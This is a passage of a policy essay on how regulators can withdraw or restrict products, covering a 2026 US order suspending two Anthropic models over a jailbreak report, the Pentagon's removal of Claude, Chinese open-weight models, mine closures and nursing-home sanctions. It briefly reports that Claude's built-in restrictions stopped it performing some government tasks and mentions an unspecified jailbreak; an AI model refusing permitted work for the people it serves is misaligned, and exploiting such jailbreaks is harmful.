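At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Anthropic would need a licence before it could let any foreign nationals use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept running.

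The government cited national security, particularly the fear that hostile actors would jailbreak the models, but did not publish the order. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an unnamed official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and said that other companies' models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It later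 tried the exploit on eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones, and found that all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is correct, withdrawing Fable prevented very little harm, and the order could fail the test for a worthwhile sanction even if users lost almost nothing.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A regulator that withdraws a model using a power created for another purpose takes on more legal risk than one with a licensing statute.

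Several commentators suspected a political motive, since the Pentagon and Anthropic had been fighting since the start of the year over military uses of Claude. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and Transformer thought it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Some evidence points the other way. There was a real report from Amazon, the controls ended within three weeks, and the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 later the same month. This evidence doesn't settle the motive, and an order without published criteria leaves room for suspicion even if officials acted in good faith.

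On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some users. According to Bove, these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic made four commitments as well:

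- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release;
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a voluntary safety standard for the whole industry.

Some of Anthropic's concessions continued work it was already doing with the government, so they may be smaller than they look. But the company had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that the risk of the government turning off its models could interfere with the sale.

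The clearest documented complaint from a user is a lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, which asked a court to strike down the order. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption and described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That figure is a poor measure of dependence, because those people had had the model for three days and most could return to what they had used the week before. They lost Fable's advantage over the next best model available to them, which for many was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. The security teams using Mythos probably had fewer good substitutes. The government restored access for some of them first, including organisations that run critical infrastructure.

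The order targeted only one group of customers, but it ended all access to the two models because Anthropic could not tell that group from the rest. A regulator that wanted to cut off everyone except hospitals would face the same problem unless the developer already knew which accounts belonged to hospitals.

The order is weak evidence about whether a regulator would revoke a licence after a breach, because it did not punish Anthropic for breaking a rule. It may still have had some deterrent value. Every developer saw the US government take a leading model away from paying customers over its maker's objections, and any who had thought this impossible would have had to reconsider. But developers could not learn from the order which conduct to avoid, and tit-for-tat regulation depends on firms being able to predict the regulator's response.

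### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude took much longer. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Under the company's terms, the military could not let Claude kill autonomously in war or use it to spy on Americans on a large scale. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

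On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News reported that her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and told contractors to stop using the products on Pentagon work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for critical national security work with no viable alternative. The unit asking had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) therefore took the memo as a sign that some use might continue after the deadline.

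Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in the March memo on 2 September. In April, Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the second memo and found that, in an important change, it no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

In June, officials were still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI for use on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work was due to finish moving the following month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays its explanation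 for the delay, which was that Claude was part of several systems, including Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence.

The whole process took about seven months from the first memo. That is the best available figure for replacing a frontier developer in critical work, but only a rough guide to the shortest possible switching time. Organisations tend to use the time they are given, and the Pentagon might have moved faster in an emergency. It also has a far larger budget than a hospital and could call on three other leading developers, although it also had to approve software for classified networks.

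The slow pace limited disruption because Claude stayed available while staff set up its replacements, but it also left the alleged danger in place. In the memo, Davies warned of potentially catastrophic risks to troops but allowed the same software to stay in systems connected with nuclear weapons for up to six months. Officials may not have believed the risk was that serious, or they may have been unable to manage without Claude, and either explanation could encourage a developer.

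A substitute may also have the same drawback as the original. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes how OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then, after a backlash, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon was leaving Anthropic over its terms, so a technically capable replacement was not enough. Similarly, a regulator that revokes a licence over poor safety testing gains little if customers move to a developer whose testing is no better.

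Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude but could not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company. Among other measures, she blocked orders for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and for military contractors to stop unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

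An appeals court in Washington, by contrast, upheld the designation made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. It ruled two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation. The 2018 law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

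For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while the wider measures remain blocked. Both courts were reviewing the actions of a dissatisfied customer, not a safety regulator. The Pentagon bore much of the disruption itself and could set its own pace, whereas a regulator would impose disruption on hospitals and banks that might be happy with the product.

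### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared this to the spread of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee had warned about the equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

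Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised the chairmen as warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen were less definite in their foreword, where they based the years and billions on experience with earlier technology such as Huawei's and wrote that replacing AI models "can take months of work". That timescale fits DoorDash's estimate of up to six months for its most deeply embedded model.

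Replacing Chinese models across the whole economy could still realistically take years, because somebody has to find them first. They made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model website over the preceding year. Companies can adapt and rename them, and build them into other products, without telling their customers. Airbnb uses versions of Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can reveal little about how widely companies use the models, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

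The search would be much easier for a closed model, since the developer knows its direct customers. The regulator would still have to trace the customers of any company that resells the model inside another product. The chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, which would help with both.

The chairmen were arguing for early action, so they had reason to emphasise the risks of delay, and no large removal had taken place that could confirm their fears. Some companies may also drop Chinese models without being forced to. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor might do so because of the geopolitical risk.

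### Whether acting early was cheaper

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use beforehand | 3 days | More than 7 months after the contract | Varies by company |
| Notice given | None | 180 days, then extended | No general order to remove them |
| Time to stop using it | Same day | About 7 months | DoorDash: from almost none to 6 months |
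| Main fallback | Anthropic's other models | Other developers' models | Other models, open or closed |
| Government's concern | Cyberattacks | Limits on military use | Chinese influence and security |
| Legal basis | Export controls | Purchasing law | Recommendations only |

These cases are consistent with dependence growing over time. The government could withdraw a three-day-old model overnight with little documented harm, but removing a model that had spent months inside military systems took most of a year. The Huawei programme also fits this pattern, though it concerned hardware.

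But the two cases differ in more than age. In June, users lost one model and kept the rest of Anthropic's range, whereas the Pentagon was giving up all of the developer's products. Withdrawing an old model might be just as painless if its maker offered a good replacement, and removing a developer might be difficult even in its first months. The June order was also temporary. Many users could wait for Fable to return, so it is unclear from the episode how long they would have needed to replace it permanently. To isolate the effect of age, a regulator would have to compare similar users who lost the same kind of service at different stages, and outage records are probably the most practical way to do that.

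The drawback of acting early is that the regulator knows least about a model when it has just come out. The Commerce Department acted on a single report whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. A few months of use would have shown more clearly whether attackers gained anything from the jailbreak, but by then more customers would have depended on Fable. A regulator can avoid some of this trade-off by testing models before release, when no customer depends on them.

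The period in which withdrawing a model causes little disruption may also be short. On 6 July, DoorDash's co-founder described the company's use of Fable 5 for difficult code review. The model had then been available to the public for little more than a week in total, and DoorDash could probably still have gone back to its previous models. A hospital would adopt a model more slowly, but a regulator that intends to act before customers depend on a model should not expect to have a year to do so.

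## Mining: closing part of a mine

A mine inspector can order everyone out of one tunnel while the rest of the mine keeps producing. This harms the public far less than taking a model away from every hospital that uses it, so the threat to do it should be more credible. Braithwaite also developed the enforcement pyramid in his work on mining.

### The coal-mine study behind the pyramid

For *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), Braithwaite studied 39 coal mine disasters and concluded that they came mostly from companies breaking the law, rather than from miners' mistakes or uncontrollable natural forces. He also visited five American coal companies with unusually low accident rates. Senior managers there backed their safety staff, line managers answered for accidents in their areas, and news of hazards reached people who could act on it.

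Punishment seemed necessary after the disasters, but the good companies did most of their safety work when no inspector was present. Braithwaite's pyramid let a regulator use both persuasion and punishment, starting with persuasion because it costs less.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because mines that never exploded broke the law too. Finding violations behind most disasters therefore does not show how much they increased the danger. But the book's practical advice is still useful. Braithwaite wanted penalties varied enough to hold managers' attention, since a company can treat a routine fine as another cost of mining coal. He also wanted companies to have more procedural protection as sanctions became more severe, an approach that later caused American regulators a good deal of trouble.

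### What an American inspector can do

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) enforces the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act). Its inspectors must visit every underground mine four times a year and every surface mine twice. The agency has no operating licence to revoke, so its toughest sanctions are various kinds of closure.

| Sanction | When MSHA can use it | What happens |
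|---|---|---|
| Citation | Any violation | The operator must fix it by a deadline or risk closure of the affected area |
| Civil penalty | After a citation | A fine based on the danger, the negligence, the operator's size and its record |
| Withdrawal order for unwarrantable failure | Another such failure within 90 days of a first serious one | Miners leave the affected area |
| Imminent-danger order | A hazard likely to kill or seriously injure before anyone can fix it | Miners leave the affected area at once |
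| Pattern-of-violations notice | Repeated serious violations at one mine | Every further serious violation closes the area where it occurs |

A violation is serious, or "significant and substantial" in the Act's wording, if it is reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness. Unwarrantable failure means conduct worse than ordinary negligence, such as failing to fix a hazard after a foreman has reported it.

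The imminent-danger order doesn't fit neatly into an enforcement pyramid, because it depends on the state of the mine, not on how the operator has behaved. An inspector can issue one without an earlier warning, court approval or proof that anybody broke a rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* title, the inspector decides how far the danger extends and orders everyone out of that area, except a few people such as those dealing with the hazard. They stay out until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. The operator has 30 days to ask for a review, but neither the courts nor the independent commission that hears mine cases may suspend the order in the meantime.

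Some of these closures are very short. In one case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, MSHA issued its orders at 8:21 a.m. because machinery lacked guards. By 8:45 the company had fitted the guards and given the miners safety training.

The operator has to make up part of the wages that miners lose in a closure. Under the U.S. Code, miners sent home by an order receive their normal pay for the rest of the shift, and those on the next shift receive up to four hours' pay. The operator owes this money even if it later gets the order overturned. If the mine was closed because the operator breached a safety standard, the idled miners can claim up to a week's pay once the order is final. An operator that defies an order and keeps people working owes them their full pay a second time.

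This rule moves some of the cost of disruption from the miners to the operator, and gives miners less reason to hope that an inspector will overlook a hazard. A legislature could similarly make a suspended AI developer reimburse its customers for what they spend on working without its product. But a week's wages would not reassure miners who thought the whole mine might close, and a hospital's losses from a suspension could be much larger than a wage bill.

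### Thirty-two years without enforcing a pattern notice

Congress created the pattern notice because of the Scotia mine in Kentucky, where two explosions in March 1976 killed 23 miners and three inspectors. The operator had fixed cited violations and then let them recur, according to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013). Closing one area at a time could not stop the recurrence. After a pattern notice, every serious violation leads to a closure, until 90 days pass without a closure or an inspection of the entire mine finds no serious violations.

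MSHA took nearly 13 years to write the regulations it needed. In 2010 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported that MSHA had still never enforced a notice (*In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations*).

MSHA limited its own power in its 1990 regulations, which contained two restrictions that Congress had not asked for. The agency would count only final citations, which left out any that the operator was still contesting, and it would warn a mine of a potential pattern before issuing a notice. Officials defended these restrictions by saying that the sanction was extraordinary. In effect, they followed Braithwaite's advice about procedural protection and made their most severe power almost impossible to use.

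Critics had warned that operators would respond by contesting every serious citation. Under the screening rules MSHA adopted in 2007, an underground mine could be listed only if it had more than 20 final serious violations in two years. An operator with 40 could therefore stay off the list by keeping 20 of them under appeal.

Between 2007 and 2009, the screening program identified 89 mines. MSHA warned 68 of them. It left out ten others because managers, worried about staff time, had capped the number of mines that each office would monitor. District managers eventually recommended nine mines for a pattern notice. MSHA issued only one, in 2008, and did not enforce it, so all nine escaped:

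- in six cases, government lawyers or the review commission caused changes to the citations that the case rested on;
- in two cases, a senior official accepted evidence of other improvements, such as training and safety audits;
- in the last case, the mine had a new owner, who received more time.

None of these reasons concerns the supply of coal. An agency can stop using a power even when nobody outside the firm depends on the firm's output, if the agency makes the procedure slow enough and expects to lose in court.

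The warnings still seem to have had some effect. Among the warned mines that stayed in operation, 94 per cent cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30 per cent. This is roughly what the theory of benign big guns predicts, since operators were reacting to a sanction that nobody had yet suffered. But a 30 per cent cut was also enough to avoid a notice, and the improvement didn't always last. Of the 62 mines warned, 13 became bad enough again within about two years to justify a second warning. Mines warned at their worst also tend to improve somewhat whatever the regulator does.

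### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the worst American coal mine disaster in 40 years. A cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays ignited methane. Coal dust that had built up over months then carried the explosion through the mine. A subsidiary of Massey Energy operated the mine.

MSHA (2012) found in an internal review that its inspectors had cited 684 violations at Upper Big Branch in 18 months and that the agency had proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties. Department of Justice figures show that the mine received 59 orders for unwarrantable failure between January 2008 and April 2010, while several mines that produced more than twice as much coal received fewer than ten. Regulators closed all or part of Upper Big Branch more than 60 times in 2009 and 2010, or almost once a week,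 according to SEJ's *Mine Received 61 Closure Orders Prior To Disaster*.

Massey could evidently tolerate these closures. Each order dealt with one hazard in one place and ended when the company had fixed it. Those limits make it practical for a regulator to order partial closures every week, but they can also make the closures tolerable for the operator.

The pattern notice was meant for such an operator, but a programming error had kept Upper Big Branch off the list of potential patterns. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigned for stricter rules, also blames Massey's delaying tactics. Correcting the error might not have saved the miners, since none of the mines that were warned ended up under the sanction. But a warning might have persuaded Massey to clean up for a few months, as it did most other operators.

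Massey also hid hazards and violations from inspectors. MSHA's accident investigators found that the company kept two sets of books and left some hazards out of the set that inspectors could read. Surface staff warned miners underground when inspectors arrived, so that the miners could fix or conceal violations. Managers threatened people who delayed production for safety reasons, and in about four years the agency received no complaint about conditions underground. The official laboratory was slow. On 15 March an inspector collected samples to check whether the operator had spread enough rock dust, which stops coal dust from exploding. The laboratory finished its tests on 7 April, two days after the explosion.

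### Pike River

On 19 November of the same year, an explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand also killed 29 men. Inspectors had the legal power to prohibit work there but had not used it. In 2012, the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy concluded that the Department of Labour should have stopped the mine from operating until its safety systems were adequate.

The commission blamed the failure on the department's lack of focus, capacity and strategy. The department had only two mines inspectors for the whole country. It assumed that Pike was obeying the law, despite ample evidence that the company wasn't. In the 48 days before the explosion, the company's staff reported methane at explosive levels 21 times, but the department relied heavily on what managers told its inspectors. The mine also lacked a proper second exit. Apart from the main tunnel, the only way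 out was by ladders up a ventilation shaft more than 100 metres high. An inspector raised the problem but let mining continue while the company planned a better exit.

Pike was a new mine that had sold very little coal, so closing it would have disrupted hardly any customers. The case for stopping work was overwhelming under the test for a worthwhile sanction. The regulator did not act because it had too few people to find out what was happening and habitually trusted the company. Making a closure less disruptive would not have helped. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own descriptions of their test results could end up in the same position.

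### Pattern notices after 2010

MSHA began to use its neglected power after Upper Big Branch. Its 2010 screening identified 53 mines for review and led to two pattern notices, the first it enforced. In 2013 it made the sanction quicker by abolishing the official warning and no longer waiting for citations to become final. Operators can still anticipate a notice by comparing their own record with the criteria on MSHA's website.

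In October 2013, the agency issued three notices in its first screening under the new rule. One went to Tram Energy, a Kentucky operator that had received 40 closure orders during the review period, more than any other mine in the country. Tram had paid $666 of about $170,000 in fines, according to the Department of Labor's *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule*, but a closure did not depend on the company's willingness to pay.

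By June 2016, no mine in the country met the criteria for a notice. The Department of Labor's *No mines eligible for a Pattern of Violations, MSHA screening shows* reported that, at the mines that had been through the process, serious violations had fallen by 66 per cent and injuries that kept miners off work by 55 per cent. For similar figures published on another occasion, the department explained that MSHA had compared inspections in the six months before it acted with inspections afterwards.

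This method probably exaggerates the effect, because it has no comparison group and starts from a period when each mine was performing badly enough to attract attention. The injury figures also come from the operators. Brody Mining, which received a notice in 2013, had failed to report eight injuries that led to 367 lost workdays.

Serious violations also fell by 54 per cent between 2010 and 2016 at the 200 mines that had the most. Very few of these mines can have received a notice, since AP counted only seven on the pattern list after 2010. Other operators may have reduced their violations because they saw what happened to those seven, which would be the deterrence MSHA hoped for. The National Mining Association, speaking to AP, credited the industry's own safety programme. American coal output also shrank over those years, which would by itself reduce the number of violations. The figures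 cannot separate these explanations.

### Studies of inspections and fines

Researchers have better evidence on inspections and fines than on closures. *Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) uses two changes made in 2007. In April, fines rose steeply. In one official example, the average fine at a coal mine went from $68 to $586. In October, MSHA promised to carry out every inspection the law required, which it had been failing to do. The study covers about 130,000 quarterly records from mines between 2004 and 2009, and separates the mines whose local office increased inspections most from the rest.

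The higher fines had no detectable effect on accidents, but Gmeiner and Gmeiner estimate that by the end of 2009 the extra inspections had reduced accidents by roughly 40 per cent at surface mines and 20 per cent at underground ones.

These estimates are large, given that inspections increased by only about 40 per cent at the surface mines and 10 per cent underground. They also depend on an assumption about what would have happened without the extra inspections. In the raw averages for underground mines, accidents fell by about 9 per cent where inspections increased most and by about 12 per cent elsewhere. However, the other mines were already improving before the change, and the model compares each group with its own earlier trend. This method is reasonable, but the finding that inspections help is more secure than the exact percentages.

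In 2004, Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth tried more than 200 versions of a statistical model on data from underground coal mines and found that regulation had essentially no effect on safety. Gmeiner and Gmeiner, who did find an effect, think the results differ because the studies measured different things. Kniesner and Leeth, like most earlier researchers, looked at whether a mine became safer after an inspection or a citation, whereas Gmeiner and Gmeiner looked at whether mines became safer once managers could expect more inspections. A manager who plans ahead has more reason to care about the next inspection than the last one. Gmeiner and Gmeiner admit that some of their effect may come from mines correcting the extra violations that inspectors found.

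A much older study, *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977), is consistent with Gmeiner and Gmeiner's. It found that inspectors appointed under a 1969 law had reduced deaths and injuries, while fines made a negligible difference.

Fines may still work if they are large enough. A 2020 study by Li, discussed by Gmeiner and Gmeiner, found that coal mines became safer after the 2007 increase, but it looked only at flagrant violations, which can carry fines of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Under the simple deterrence condition, an eightfold increase in a fine should matter far more than a 40 per cent increase in inspections. It apparently did not, perhaps because $586 is still trivial to a coal company. MSHA imposed its largest fine ever, $10.8 million for Upper Big Branch, after the deaths there.

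None of these results isolates the effect of a closure order. Inspectors close the most dangerous areas, so a simple comparison would show more accidents where there were more closures. More inspections also mean more chances of a closure, so part of the effect Gmeiner and Gmeiner attribute to inspections may come from the fear of losing a shift's production.

### The only alumina refinery in the United States

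Two pattern notices were in force in January 2025, both in Louisiana. MSHA had issued one to Morton Salt's Weeks Island mine in December 2022 and the other to Atalco's Gramercy plant in July 2023. The Gramercy plant refines alumina, the raw material for aluminium. The Mine Act covers it even though it is not a mine in the ordinary sense.

Atalco is the closest parallel in this record to an indispensable AI developer. It runs the only alumina refinery operating in the United States, according to Mining Weekly's *Washington commits $450m to revive Atalco, build gallium capacity* (2026). Kitco (2026) reported that Atalco's funding for the year had reached $800 million by August 2026, half of it from the Department of War. The government wants to rely less on China for critical minerals.

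A government with that aim would be very unlikely to shut the refinery down for safety violations. But MSHA could still impose its toughest sanction, because the notice closes areas of the plant one at a time. By January 2025, inspectors had issued 106 withdrawal orders at Gramercy under the notice, or about six a month, according to the Department of Labor.

The orders had not reformed the plant by October 2024, 15 months after the notice, when an inspection found 24 serious violations. The Department of Labor complained of a "troubling culture" and recurring hazards. Morton Salt did better in the end. It had received 96 withdrawal orders by January 2025, and in April MSHA (2025) announced that it had lifted Morton's notice, more than two years after issuing it.

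Partial closure therefore remained usable against a producer that the country could not easily replace. It is much less clear whether it was enough to change that producer's behavior. Government money may even have weakened its effect, since an owner who expects support can more easily withstand lost production.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

Mine closures stayed effective where they were local, quick and reversible. A local closure leaves most of the output untouched, and a quick one stops the danger before it does more harm. If a closure is reversible, an inspector's mistake loses only a few hours' production, so legislators can let the inspector act first and hear objections later. MSHA had trouble when it built a long procedure around the pattern notice, even though the notice itself only leads to more local closures. The same reasoning would support letting an AI regulator impose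 a short, partial stop immediately and hold a hearing afterward, while requiring much more before a long or general stop.

But even a short stop would be harder on the users of an AI model than on the customers of a mine. The mine's customers can buy coal elsewhere or burn what they have in stock, but a hospital can't stockpile the answers it will need from a model tomorrow. Closing a mine also protects people by removing them from the danger, so most of those who lose work are people whose lives were at risk. Withdrawing a model from a hospital might harm its patients in order to protect strangers from a cyberattack, and the patients could reasonably object.

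Repairs may also take longer for an AI model than for a mine. A company can fit a machine guard in 24 minutes, but users went without Fable 5 for 19 days. Even a legally reversible stop can last long enough for a hospital to need a replacement.

Mine inspectors can also see or measure many hazards on the spot, such as methane in the air or a missing roof support, though Upper Big Branch showed how much an operator could still hide from them. An inspector can't observe a model's dangerous capability this directly, and often only the developer will have run the test that reveals it. An AI regulator would need its own access to models and test results before it could use anything like an imminent-danger order, and would have to decide beforehand which results justify one.

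An AI regulator would also need to escalate its response to repeated breaches. If each stop ended as soon as the developer had patched the latest fault, a large developer could absorb the stops, as Massey did. Under a pattern notice, each new serious violation automatically leads to closure, but MSHA could compare thousands of mines to decide which had a pattern. With only a handful of frontier developers, an AI regulator would have no meaningful industry average, and would have to fix in advance the number of breaches that triggers a wider or longer stop.

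## Nursing homes: regulators who could not easily close the home

Closing a nursing home, unlike closing a mine tunnel, forces people out of their homes. Many residents are too frail to move safely, and they may have nowhere else to go. Nursing-home regulators have therefore long faced the problem that an AI regulator would face with a developer whose users could not quickly replace it.

The American government pays for much of the country's nursing-home care through Medicare and Medicaid, its health programmes for older and poorer people. Before 1987, its main sanction against a bad home was to end these payments. That could force the home to close, and officials seldom did it. Like the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, they had few penalties that were more than a minor inconvenience but less than ruinous.

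### Sanctions short of closure

A 1987 law added milder sanctions. State inspectors visit each home and propose sanctions, and the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decides whether to impose them. *Nursing Homes* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, shows how often CMS used each sanction between 2000 and 2005.

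| Sanction | Effect on the home | When CMS can use it | Share of all sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $50 to $10,000 a day, or $1,000 to $10,000 for a single episode | At once, but the home need not pay until its appeals end | 54% |
| Denial of payment for new admissions | No public money for new residents until the home corrects its violations | Usually after 15 days' notice; compulsory after 3 months of violations | 26% |
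| Temporary management | An outside manager can replace staff, spend money and change procedures | When violations have harmed or endangered residents | Part of a 19% share that includes monitoring, training and correction plans |
| Termination | No public money for any resident | Usually after 15 days' notice; compulsory after 6 months of violations | Under 1% |

The deadlines were meant to bind CMS as well as the homes. After six months of violations, officials had to end a home's funding. If residents were in immediate jeopardy, meaning at risk of death or serious injury, the home had 23 days to remove the danger. The American system had a range of penalties and a compulsory top sanction, so it had most of what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

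### Homes that complied for a few months

GAO followed 63 homes in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas from 2000 to 2005. It had chosen them for an earlier study because they had serious or lasting problems, so the results describe how sanctions work on bad homes rather than typical ones.

Thirty-one of the 63 homes repeatedly corrected their violations and then broke the rules again. Eight did so at least seven times. The median home stayed within the rules for only 133 days after correcting its violations, and state officials told GAO that the improvement from a sanction might last about six months.

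CMS could fine homes up to $3,000 a day for violations that fell short of immediate jeopardy, but the median fine between 2003 and 2005 was $350. One official said that CMS hesitated to go above $200, partly because it feared bankrupting homes, and admitted that the fines were too low to make homes take notice.

A report quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties* suggests that fines below half a per cent of a home's annual revenue from patients may not deter violations, while very large ones could damage its finances. A home with revenue of $10 million would have to pay the median daily fine for 143 days before the total reached half a per cent.

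Homes could also delay paying fines by appealing. The health department's inspector general found in 2005 that the government took an average of 420 days to collect a fine when a home appealed, about twice as long as when it didn't. GAO wanted a rule for nursing homes similar to the one in federal surface mining law, which gives an operator 30 days to pay a fine or place the money in escrow, even if it appeals. Three appeals courts have upheld that requirement.

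Denials of payment had a different weakness. A home that corrected its violations during the notice period escaped the sanction altogether. In 2000, CMS tried to stop this by ordering immediate sanctions for any home that harmed residents on two successive inspections, but the rule had loopholes:

- If the home had not corrected the first violation by the time inspectors found the second, the second did not count. The slowest homes could therefore escape.
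- A routine inspection that found no harm wiped the record clean.

On seven visits in nine months, inspectors found that a Pennsylvania home had harmed residents, yet only two pairs of visits triggered the rule. Across the 63 homes, the rule applied 69 times, and GAO found no record of a sanction in 15 of those cases. Even an "immediate" denial of payment usually took effect more than a month after the inspection. Of the 27 homes that triggered the rule, 18 did so again.

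CMS also worried that the rule had made state inspectors less willing to record serious violations. At these 63 homes, the average number recorded per home fell by 61 per cent between the first and second halves of the period, but GAO doubted that care had improved that much. In 2005, inspectors cited 4 per cent of homes in Florida for serious violations and 44 per cent in Connecticut, probably more because of differences between inspectors than between homes. A heavy automatic penalty for a particular finding could similarly discourage an AI regulator's staff from making that finding.

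CMS tried closer supervision as well. Under the Special Focus Facility programme, which began in January 1999, each state chose two troubled homes for inspection every six months instead of every year. By September 2000, inspectors had kept to this schedule at little more than half of the original 110 homes. Because every state had two places, California had no more than Wyoming. In late 2004, CMS added more homes, changed how states selected them, and strengthened the sanctions for any that failed to improve within 18 months. That deadline is at least better than a single follow-up visit for dealing with homes that relapse after a few months.

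### Why termination rarely happened

CMS announced 118 compulsory terminations against the 63 homes and carried out none of them. It also announced five discretionary terminations and carried out two, but one of those two homes later rejoined the programmes. Nine other homes closed voluntarily, and four of them reopened.

The compulsory terminations failed because a home could avoid one by correcting its violations shortly before the six months ran out, even if it lapsed soon afterwards. CMS was sometimes lenient about discretionary deadlines too. In 2001 it postponed one Texas home's termination three times, from April to September, and then cancelled it. Inspectors later cited the home for eight harmful violations, including employing convicted abusers. At a home in California, a resident choked to death when staff had no working suction machine, and inspectors still found none two days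 later. CMS announced that home's termination four times in six years, but the home was still open in November 2006.

Officials told GAO that they held back because residents might have no other home nearby, because a move could traumatise them, and because families and others pressed for homes to stay open. GAO checked the first reason for four of the worst homes and found that each had between 2 and 37 other nursing homes within ten miles. This suggests that officials sometimes assumed a home was indispensable without checking. It does not prove that residents could have moved, because the nearby homes may not have had free beds or the right staff.

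Regulators also had reasons for leniency besides concern for residents. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) quotes an Ohio regulator as saying that the state would not close a home whose owner was a major donor to the governor's campaign, though it might get the owner to "fix the place up". In another case, inspectors in an American city thought that a home with rats and serious failures of care should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer had recently given them a hard time over a different home and they did not want to go through that again. Regulators in this position can cite residents' welfare as the reason for keeping a home open even when it is not the real one.

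### What Australian managers responded to

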